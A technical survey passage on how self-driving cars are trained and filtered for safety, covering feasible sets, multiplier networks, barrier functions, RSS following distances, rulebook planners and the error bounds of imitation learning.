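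A critic can learn V from experience. Its target is the larger of the current violation and the value of the next state, whereas an ordinary cost critic adds the two. Safe steps later in the trip therefore can't offset one dangerous moment.

A planner can approximate the feasible set by looking further ahead. When Yang and colleagues gave a braking controller a short look-ahead, it crashed from some states where braking earlier would have prevented the collision. With a look-ahead of ten steps, or one second, the states from which it stayed safe nearly matched the feasible set. The look-ahead has to cover the time the car needs to stop, which is two seconds when it is travelling at 20 metres per second.

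The usual way to calculate V exactly is to divide the state space into a grid, but real driving has too many states for this, as it does for the linear programme. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate V, usually without a guarantee that the estimate is right. The definition of danger also has to include every relevant hazard. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, h combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability, because a swerve that clears the obstacle can still end in a skid.

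With an estimate of the feasible set, training can use different aims inside and outside it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise reward inside the set and reduce future violations outside it. They proved that the set of states the policy can keep safe grows with each round of their basic algorithm, and the method had no violations on small tasks. *SaFeR* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes to test cars, also uses the feasible set, as a constraint so that the tested car could in theory still avoid a crash.

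### A multiplier for every state

Feasible Actor-Critic, proposed by Ma and colleagues, requires the expected future cost from every feasible starting state to be at most d, instead of limiting only the average across starting states. Each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, so a neural network learns a function λ(s). Training adjusts λ(s) at each state by the same rule as a single multiplier.

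In theory, λ(s) settles at zero in states where the limit makes no difference, and at a finite value where the car is right at the limit. It grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit, so a very high value marks an infeasible state. In practice, the researchers had to choose a cut-off, and they used 2 in their tests. The method still averages over what happens after each starting state, so it doesn't guarantee that every trip will be safe.

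Ma and colleagues compared the new method with three methods that limit average cost, on two Safety Gym tasks. They counted a run as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. With the new method, 3 of 100 runs were dangerous on one task and 8 on the other, compared with 52 to 73 and 47 to 77 for the other methods. The new method also earned less reward on both tasks, and only about 6% of its actions were unsafe on average, against 10% to 17% for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution overall. Giving the other methods a stricter average limit would have tested this.

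The paper also proves that the best policy under state-wise limits earns at least as much reward as the best one under an average limit, but the two rewards can only be equal. Another theorem in the paper shows that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit in each of them also meets it on average. Adding the state-wise limits only removes options, so it can't raise the best achievable reward.

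A multiplier network is harder to train than a single multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons besides the usual delay. A neural network can't easily change its output for one state alone, so raising the multiplier near a hazard can also raise it in safe areas nearby. And as the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, so the multiplier there can fall even though the hazard remains.

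The new method combines the squared penalty described earlier with a different way of updating the network. For each sampled state, it first calculates what the multiplier should become:

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(F(s) − d))

Here F(s) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state s onwards, and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. If λ is 2, ρ is 5 and F is 0.2 above the limit, the target is 3. The network is then trained to output these targets by supervised learning. The older approach adjusts the network's weights directly in response to violations, which can change λ(s) by the wrong amount.

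Tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of each, compared the method with seven others. It had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its training curves were steadier. Going back to direct updates while keeping the squared penalty made training oscillate more. In a task with obstacles, the area of high learned multipliers around each obstacle grew with speed, as it should when braking takes longer. The older network rated almost everywhere as dangerous at high speed.

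None of the eight tasks involved driving, and the convergence proof assumes convex constraints and exact networks. The experiments also used a limit of 0.1 instead of zero to avoid overly cautious policies. That limit allows, for instance, a 10% chance of one unsafe step in the immediate future.

### An earlier test in driving

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined an average limit with a check on the near future. The long-term constraint limited expected cost over the whole trip. For the short-term constraint, they trained a network to predict whether the next five steps would stay free of danger, as defined by rules on speed, time to collision and heading.

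The policy was trained on 20 random MetaDrive maps and tested on 20 new ones. The cost was 1 for each collision or departure from the lane.

| Method | Trips that reached the destination | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |

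The short-term check seems to have helped, since PPO-Lagrangian, which is much the same method without it, did worse. But the car still had more than one collision or lane departure per trip. The check covers only five steps, or half a second at MetaDrive's default rate, while a car at the study's top speed of 80 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop, even with the strong brakes of the earlier example. The rule on time to collision extends the check somewhat, but it doesn't establish that the car is in the feasible set.

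The new method had a higher cost than a method with a fixed penalty at roundabouts (0.88 against 0.60) and junctions (0.64 against 0.46). Hu and colleagues explain that other vehicles, which the simulator controlled with simple rules, ran into their car while it waited cautiously to give way.

### When no policy can meet the limit

The main argument against strict constraints is that other road users can make them impossible to satisfy. Suppose a self-driving car and an oncoming car are each travelling at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road and will pass with 2 metres between them. One second before they pass, when they are 40 metres apart, the other driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The oncoming car crosses the gap in that second, which leaves the self-driving car almost no time to react. A strict definition of the feasible set requires the car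 to have a safe response to everything that others might do. If they might do anything, hardly any state on an ordinary two-lane road meets this requirement, because another driver could hit even a parked car.

Proofs of safety assume some limits on how other road users behave. The proof in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes that, beyond the planner's horizon, human drivers won't make "excessively irrational or deliberately adversarial" manoeuvres. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* instead permits a small, capped amount of risk at each step, because requiring zero risk can leave the car with no permitted action.

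What a car assumes about other drivers has a large effect on how it drives. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car, both travelling at 20 metres per second and able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle takes half a second to react. If the worst the car in front can do is brake fully, a gap of 10 metres is enough, because both cars need 25 metres to stop and the ego vehicle covers another 10 before it starts braking. If the car in front might stop dead, for example by hitting something, the gap must be 35 metres. In heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the ego vehicle would have to fall back each time. Designers can require safety in every state against a driver who brakes hard, but for rarer events they may have to accept a limit on the probability of a collision.

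## Can unsafe actions be corrected while the car is driving?

A safety filter can correct unsafe actions while the car is driving. It checks each action the policy outputs and replaces any that would be unsafe. Constrained training, by contrast, ends before the car reaches the road, and it adjusts its multiplier using averages over many trips. A filter can be added to any policy, including one trained with no constraint. Some planners use no learned policy and instead solve a small constrained problem several times a second.

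### Masking unsafe manoeuvres

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can remove the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) did this for a left turn at a junction without signs or lights. The policy could wait, or go with an acceleration of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second squared. For each acceleration, the filter predicted the ego vehicle's path through the whole turn, and the paths of the other cars if they kept their current speed. It put a margin around each prediction, starting at 2 metres for the other cars and growing with time. If the ego vehicle's margin overlapped another car's at any point, the filter removed that acceleration from the list. If none was left, the ego vehicle waited.

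The policy then learned by trial and error to choose among the options the filter left. One version earned reward for keeping its distance from other cars, and another lost reward whenever it made them brake. Neither collided in 20,000 simulated turns of training. In heavy traffic the distance-keeping policy tended to go as soon as the filter allowed it, while in light traffic it often waited a little longer for a bigger gap. A fixed rule with a wider margin did much worse, so learning improved performance beyond what the filter achieved alone.

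The proof behind the method guarantees less safety than this record suggests. In Isele and colleagues' worked example, the chance that another car leaves its margin is at most about 0.9%, and these bounds add up over all the cars nearby. The proof also assumes that drivers behave much as past data predict and try to avoid a collision.

### Projecting an action onto the safe side

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a filter can't check every option. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead calculate the smallest change that makes an action safe. Their "safety layer" uses a danger signal c, such as closeness to an obstacle, which must not exceed a limit C. A neural network estimates g, how strongly each part of the action affects the signal, so the predicted signal after action a is c + g · a.

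The actions that keep this prediction at or below C form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the proposed action a₀ is on the wrong side, the layer moves it to the nearest point on the boundary:

a = a₀ − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g · a₀ − C) / (g · g))

This λ is a Lagrange multiplier too, but a formula gives its value at every step.

Suppose the signal is 0.6 and the limit is 1, with sensitivities of 0.8 for acceleration and 0.6 for steering towards the obstacle. The policy proposes an acceleration of 1 and no steering, which would raise the signal to 1.4. The formula gives λ = 0.4, so the corrected action is an acceleration of 0.68 with steering of −0.24. The car therefore accelerates less and steers slightly away from the obstacle, which brings the signal to exactly 1.

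Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. They recorded no violations in any of the ten training runs per task, whereas penalties in the reward never prevented all violations. But walls don't move as traffic does, and the formula assumes that only one constraint matters at a time, while a car may have one vehicle close ahead and another alongside. The layer also checks only one step ahead. The researchers allowed for momentum by setting the limit slightly short of the wall, but a car at 20 metres per second would need a margin as long as its stopping distance.

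The network also needs varied data. When the researchers trained it on steadier actions instead of random ones, its predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few violent manoeuvres, so a layer trained on them may be least accurate in emergencies, when it is most needed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the car slow down progressively as it nears danger. Let h be the safety margin, positive when the car is safe (the opposite sign to the h used for the feasible set). The filter allows only actions for which

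dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it can't shrink at all. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never goes below zero, as long as it can always carry out an action that the filter allows.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, apply the idea to a car following another. Their margin is h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. (The 1.8 seconds comes from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h.) The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, where v_lead is the speed of the car in front, so the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

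a ≤ (v_lead − v + αh) / 1.8

Suppose α is 0.5, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the car in front at 15.

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 m | 20 | +2.8 m/s² |
| 46 m | 10 | 0 |
| 40 m | 4 | −1.7 m/s² |
| 36 m | 0 | −2.8 m/s² |

The car can close the gap while it is far away, but it has to start braking well before the margin runs out. At each moment, it chooses the best acceleration within the limit by solving a quadratic programme, which computers can do very quickly. In the version by Ames and colleagues, the car can miss its desired speed but must keep the safe gap.

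The inequality can require more braking than the car can produce. For example, if the car in front is stationary and the margin is zero, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have to brake at 11 metres per second squared. Ames and colleagues therefore derive a stricter barrier, under which a state is safe only if the available braking is enough from that state. This brings its safe set close to the feasible set. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) presents a method that adjusts the constraint when braking limits change and makes the car less cautious in a cruise-control test.

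*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can also create places where the system comes to rest short of its goal. For example, if a controller aims straight at a goal behind an obstacle, the smallest change that makes "go forward" safe may be "stop", and the car then stays there.

### Model predictive control

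Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds of driving at once. At every step it looks for the sequence of actions u₁ to u_N that will

minimise J(u, x)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with x₁ the car's current state

no overlap with the predicted position of any other vehicle

every uₖ within the limits of the steering, engine and brakes

J measures how far the car deviates from the desired path and speed and how harsh its control is, and f models how the car moves. The car carries out only the first action, then measures its surroundings and solves the problem again. Safety is a state-wise constraint over a short horizon, but when predictions are uncertain, a planner can limit the probability of a collision instead.

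The full problem is hard to solve quickly because good plans can be far apart. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but every plan in between hits it. A common shortcut simplifies the problem around the previous plan, which makes it fast to solve but tends to keep the car on the same side as before. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* uses a policy trained by constrained reinforcement learning to generate a different starting plan, which the controller then refines under its own collision constraints. In a simulated highway test, the combination was safer and performed better than either part alone.

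### A safe following distance

A plan that covers only a few seconds can fail to account for a crash that happens just after it ends. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this by expressing future safety as a distance that the car can check now. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as an alternative to proving safety by the number of miles driven (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017).

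Consider one car following another in the same lane, at speeds v_r (rear) and v_f (front). In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min.

Before braking, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from speed u at a constant rate b takes u²/2b metres. The gap must therefore be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

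d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, after the response time, the front car is losing speed faster. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one until both stop, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_min and b_max. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second,

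d = 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 = 34.1 metres

Most of this gap allows the rear car to brake gently. If the rear car also braked at 8 metres per second squared, 7.6 metres would be enough.

When the gap falls below d, the car must start braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. Beyond this simple case, RSS also assumes that other drivers don't cut in recklessly and that they avoid crashes when they safely can.

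The safe distance between two cars driving towards each other in one lane is based on both braking. With Hasuo's values and both cars at 20 metres per second, it is 118 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states formal safety theorems for both the same-direction and head-on cases. If the oncoming driver doesn't brake, the cars can still collide, but under RSS that driver is responsible. The guarantee is therefore only that the car won't cause a crash.

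Hasuo describes how to combine RSS with a learned policy. The policy drives as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and brakes, then returns control once the gap is safe. The safety proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so the policy can be arbitrarily complicated. But each RSS rule applies to one kind of scenario, so the policy has no such protection in scenarios without a rule.

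### When the rules conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. RSS prevents some conflicts by treating each neighbouring car separately and applying the strictest limit on acceleration. It never requires a car to speed up because another is approaching from behind, since the car might also have to brake for a car in front. In an emergency, it puts avoiding a crash first. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* says a car should swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if that breaks lane rules, unless swerving would cause another collision.

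A rulebook extends this idea to every rule the car has to follow. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* as a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a score for how badly an outcome violates it. They used rulebooks on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In the simplest case, with all rules in a single order, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break ties.

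Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car's rules rank avoiding collisions first, obeying lane markings second and avoiding delay third. Waiting behind the lorry violates only the lowest rule, so under a strict ranking the car waits for ever rather than cross the line. The designer has to foresee such cases and provide for them, for instance by adding an exception for blocked lanes.

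Strict rankings also take time to compute, because the planner has to solve a separate problem for each level. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) solve a single problem instead. They sort nine families of rules into four tiers for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1, in that order. The controller can break a rule, but it is penalised by the square of the violation (the "slack") multiplied by the tier's weight. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute, so the controller can break even the collision rule.

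The weights favour the higher tiers but do not guarantee their priority. Taking 2 millimetres off the 3-metre collision buffer incurs the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 0.4 metres per second. This strongly favours the buffer, but as with any penalty, the controller can still give up some of the buffer to reduce speeding. The advantage is that the controller always has a plan, and it records which rules it relaxed and by how much, so engineers can check its decisions afterwards.

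In 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, the controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and 91.8% and 91.5% for two other planners. When all four tiers had equal weights, the controller's shortfall against the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million increased it to 1.03 points, so ranking the tiers, rather than using large weights, improved compliance.

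However, the controller had some serious lapses that the average doesn't show. It obeyed the rule on staying on the drivable surface 97.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the human. Its better following distances partly made up for this in the average, but letting one offset the other ignores the rulebook's priorities.

The controller was also sometimes too slow. It replans ten times a second, and a typical solution took 28 milliseconds on a workstation, but the slowest took 5.7 seconds. A time limit cut the slowest to 104 milliseconds, but about 12% of the calculations then stopped early with the best plan found so far. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and do not claim that it is formally safe.

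### Recoverability policy editing

Unlike the filters above, *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) considers how well the learned policy would cope with danger. It defines the policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy would stay safe forever. This set is narrower than the feasible set described earlier, which allows for the best possible driver. The recoverable set contains the states outside the policy's feasible set from which some correction can bring the car safely back into it.

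Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its policy never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, although the brakes can manage 10. The policy needs 40 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car is outside the policy's feasible set, but it can recover by braking fully. After about 0.6 seconds of full braking, it has slowed to 14 metres per second and is 20 metres from the obstacle, so the policy can stop it without further correction. If the obstacle had been 15 metres away, no correction would have been enough.

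The edited policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction and g is a gate. The gate is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set, where the original policy drives unchanged. Training rewards corrections that bring the car back quickly.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many of them rare or hazardous. The original policy crashed or left the road in 244. The edited policy was safe in 117 of those (48%), but became unsafe in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original had handled safely. Unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a 43% reduction. Retraining the whole network by reinforcement learning on the same data fixed almost as many of the unsafe scenarios (45.5%), but made 593 safe ones unsafe. The comparison is strong evidence for leaving a working policy unchanged in most situations.

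The guarantee is much stronger than these results, but it depends on conditions that real traffic doesn't meet. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if it starts in the feasible set and every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that each state and action lead to exactly one next state. If an approaching driver might either yield or go, a state may be safe in one case and not in the other, and the definitions don't cover such states. We can treat the driver's choice as a disturbance, but the theorem then covers only choices from which the car can recover, and it doesn't establish how common those are.

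The proof also requires exact knowledge of both sets, but the real system estimates them with neural networks. The training labels for the feasible set come from simulations of limited length, so a state that leads to a crash after the simulation ends can be labelled safe. The gate opens when the network's feasibility score falls below 0.3 and its recoverability score is at least 0.1, and it closes when feasibility rises above 0.9. If the feasibility score is too high, the correction comes late or never, and if it is too low, the system interferes with good driving. The test results can't show how many of the 127 unrepaired scenarios were beyond recovery and how many the networks misjudged.

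### Can a filter be relied on?

Every filter depends on perception. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the filter calculates a safe action for a road without one. Smaller errors matter too. In the RSS example, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 metres per second reduces the calculated gap from 34 to 29 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object, and Hasuo points to versions of RSS that allow for measurement error. Redundancy doesn't help if the systems fail together, as they might in heavy rain, and allowing for error requires a larger gap. The tests of the rulebook controller didn't include perception errors, because the simulator supplied the true positions.

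Keeping larger gaps makes the car more cautious, which can hold up traffic. Isele and colleagues accept that their filter blocks some safe actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for the RSS parameters, so that a car doesn't have to prepare for everything physically possible. Assuming that the car will brake harder would shorten the gap it needs in front, but the driver behind may not be able to brake as hard. Hasuo cites a version of RSS that allows smaller gaps by letting the car swerve as well as brake. Guan and Li's method intervened in only 6% of the scenarios that the original policy had handled safely, so a filter doesn't have to interfere often.

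A filter can also act too late. Barrier functions avoid this by limiting the car well before it reaches the boundary, and RSS does so by setting a gap large enough for gentle braking. Planning ahead helps only if the plan is long enough. The rulebook controller plans 3 seconds ahead, but with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second.

Guan and Li's main example shows how much timing matters. As the car slowed for a red light, another vehicle pulled out from the side, and the original policy braked harder but still crashed. The edited policy made three brief corrections that sped the car up, and the car passed with 0.53 metres to spare. Without either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. The other vehicle was following a recording and couldn't react, so a real driver might have made the escape easier or harder. The method's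 definition of safety covers only collisions and leaving the road, so it doesn't discourage the car from running the red light.

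## How safe is a car that learns by imitating human drivers?

Every method described so far requires someone to define danger in advance, as a cost, a margin or a rule. Imitation learning instead relies on people mostly driving safely.

It is reasonable to assume that human drivers are safe enough to imitate, since no learned policy described so far has come close to the American rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Fleets of cars also record large amounts of human driving. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that copying it needs no hand-written reward. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) add in *DexDICE* that a safety cost can be as hard to specify as a reward, because what is safe depends on context. For example, a human driver may slow down beside a parked ice-cream van, but few designers would think to write a rule for that.

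### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning learns from pairs of a state s and the action a that the human took there. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average over the recordings of

−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Policies that output a path often minimise the distance between their path and the human's instead.

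Neither loss measures danger. A plan that passes a cyclist half a metre closer than the human driver did has the same distance error as one that passes half a metre further away, so training corrects both equally.

### How errors build up

As described earlier, one mistake can take a cloned policy outside its recordings, where further mistakes are more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate:

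J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* is the human's policy. The error rate ε is the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the human in a state that the human reached. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case, it then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the at most T remaining steps.

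At ten decisions per second, ten seconds of driving takes 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the added cost over those steps can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound is much lower if the expert also shows the policy what to do in the states that the policy itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

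The error rate now applies to the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the future cost if the expert drives from then on. If u is 1, the added cost over 100 steps is at most 0.1. A u of 1 is realistic for a slight drift, which a human can correct within a few steps. But if a wrong action makes a long series of costs unavoidable, u can be nearly as large as T, and the corrections bring no improvement.

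For collisions alone, the difference is smaller. If a crash costs 1 and ends the trip, no trip can cost more than 1, so by the same reasoning the added crash probability is at most Tε, or 0.1, even for plain cloning. That still allows a crash every 100 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, the error rate would have to be below two in a billion for the bound to match one crash per 500,000 miles. Real policies do better than this worst case because most errors don't cause a crash, but we can't tell from the theory how much better.

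*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the logarithmic loss above, the added cost can grow in proportion to T instead of T². This requires a consistent expert and a single network for all time steps that can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under those conditions, and without further assumptions, querying the expert during training can't improve on cloning.

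However, that analysis assumes that the policy matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time. A policy can do so when it chooses between "wait" and "go", but not when it sets a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even if the system naturally settles after a disturbance. If a deviation grew by 5% per step, one centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

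The result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, however they learn from the recordings. It concerns the hardest problems of this kind, so it doesn't mean that every cloned car will drift off the road. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, whereas engineers know a car's own motion well. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies can get around the result by committing to several actions at once ("action chunking") or by using diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. More varied demonstrations help too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and varied demonstrations in more detail.

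### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict human actions accurately by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the policy can learn to brake only when the light is on. When the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car never brakes.

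The car's past motion can mislead a policy in the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic video game, in which a policy that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted human driving better than one without it, but drove worse. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out recordings was 0.83, against 0.99 for the policy without the history. However, it drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average, against 3.4. The number of collisions varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

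de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert's decisions really depend on. They do this either by asking the expert about the states where the subsets disagree most, or by letting the policies act and comparing their returns. The second option means letting confused policies drive, which for a car requires a good simulator.

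The problem persists in current systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two well-known forms in driving and robotics: policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that repeat their previous action. Each has so far needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another form. More data may not help, because a shortcut that holds in every recording fits a larger set equally well.

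### Few examples of danger

Recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to escape from danger. American drivers average 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles. Near misses are more common but still rare, and they are the situations in which a policy most needs to act correctly. Humans also avoid many near misses by slowing down early, so the recordings show the precaution but not the danger that prompted it.

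### ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to supply the missing examples artificially. They trained a policy on about 60 days of continuous human driving, roughly 26 million examples after filtering. The policy took a top-down picture of the road and the objects on it as input and produced a path. Pure imitation wasn't enough, because on a narrow street, for example, the car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

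The researchers made four changes. They hid the car's past motion in half of the examples, because the policy could otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. They altered some recorded paths by shifting the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turning the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the human driver's endpoint. They added losses for overlapping with another object or leaving the road. They also switched off the imitation loss in a random half of the examples to give the other losses more influence.

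They tested each combination in simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario. The policy with only the first change never recovered when it started off-centre and at an angle before a bend. Policies trained with altered paths recovered in at least half of the variations, and the complete version recovered in all of them. The complete version hit a parked car in 10% of variations. Every other version hit it about half the time, including those trained with both altered paths and collision losses, so the improvement depended on sometimes not imitating the human at all.

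The complete version did not perform best behind a slow car, where it was too aggressive in two variations and grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass. It drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

### Learning from takeovers

The lower bound applies only if an expert provides corrections in the states that the policy reaches. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, collects these corrections in rounds. In each round, the policy drives, the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken, and training restarts on all the data collected so far. This is awkward for cars because the expert has to judge the right steering for a car that isn't responding to them, while a partly trained policy can drive it into danger.

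Supervising drivers provide a more practical source of corrections whenever they take over from a car on the road. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording ran from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

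Some of the drivers' corrections came too late, so a policy that copied them would learn to react late. Others were unnecessary, and copying them would discourage good manoeuvres. Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternatives for each moment before a takeover. They moved the human's correction earlier in half-second steps and added variations of the 32 paths that the car's planner had proposed.

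A second network learned to score these alternatives. In ordinary driving, it learned to give the highest score to the path closest to the recorded one. In the six seconds before a takeover, it also learned to score the recorded path below the alternatives, since that path had led someone to intervene. If the best alternative then scored clearly higher than the recorded path, that alternative became the new training target.

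| Policy | Success rate | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 70.9% | – |
| Trained to copy the takeovers | 75.3% | 15% |
| Trained on the improved targets | 81.6% | 37% |

Correcting the humans' timing and choices therefore more than doubled the benefit of the takeovers. The closed-loop tests used scenes reconstructed from real recordings, so they don't show how the updated policy performs on the road. Moving a correction earlier can also create a bad training target. In two of the four examples Ren and colleagues illustrate, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area, and only the scoring network prevented training from using them.

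In simulation, a trained policy can take the place of the human supervisor. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, a "teacher" policy takes over when the student's safety cost passes a threshold, which adjusts as the student improves. The method had 75% fewer crashes than PPO-Lagrangian and a 7% higher average speed. But the teacher learned in a simpler simulated environment, so its advice can be wrong in the new one. The method therefore gives less weight to interventions that the student would have been unlikely to choose.

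*Lao Siji* (2026) removes the supervisor. The researchers let a version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drive through reconstructed scenes. When the car reached places the recorded human had never been, they corrected it using only the human's position within the lane. On turns, the number of scenes in which the car left its route fell from 21 to 3, and the number in which it ended off the road fell from 14 to 6. Longer training on the recordings alone gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions but added the most at-fault failures.

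### Imitation with a reward for safety

Another remedy is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator, so that the policy experiences the results of its mistakes. The best-known early study is by Waymo researchers. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained the policy to maximise

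E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + w E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the usual expected reward, averaged over simulated driving. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective, averaged over the human recordings, and w is a fixed weight. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the policy learns only from the reward in situations the recordings don't cover.

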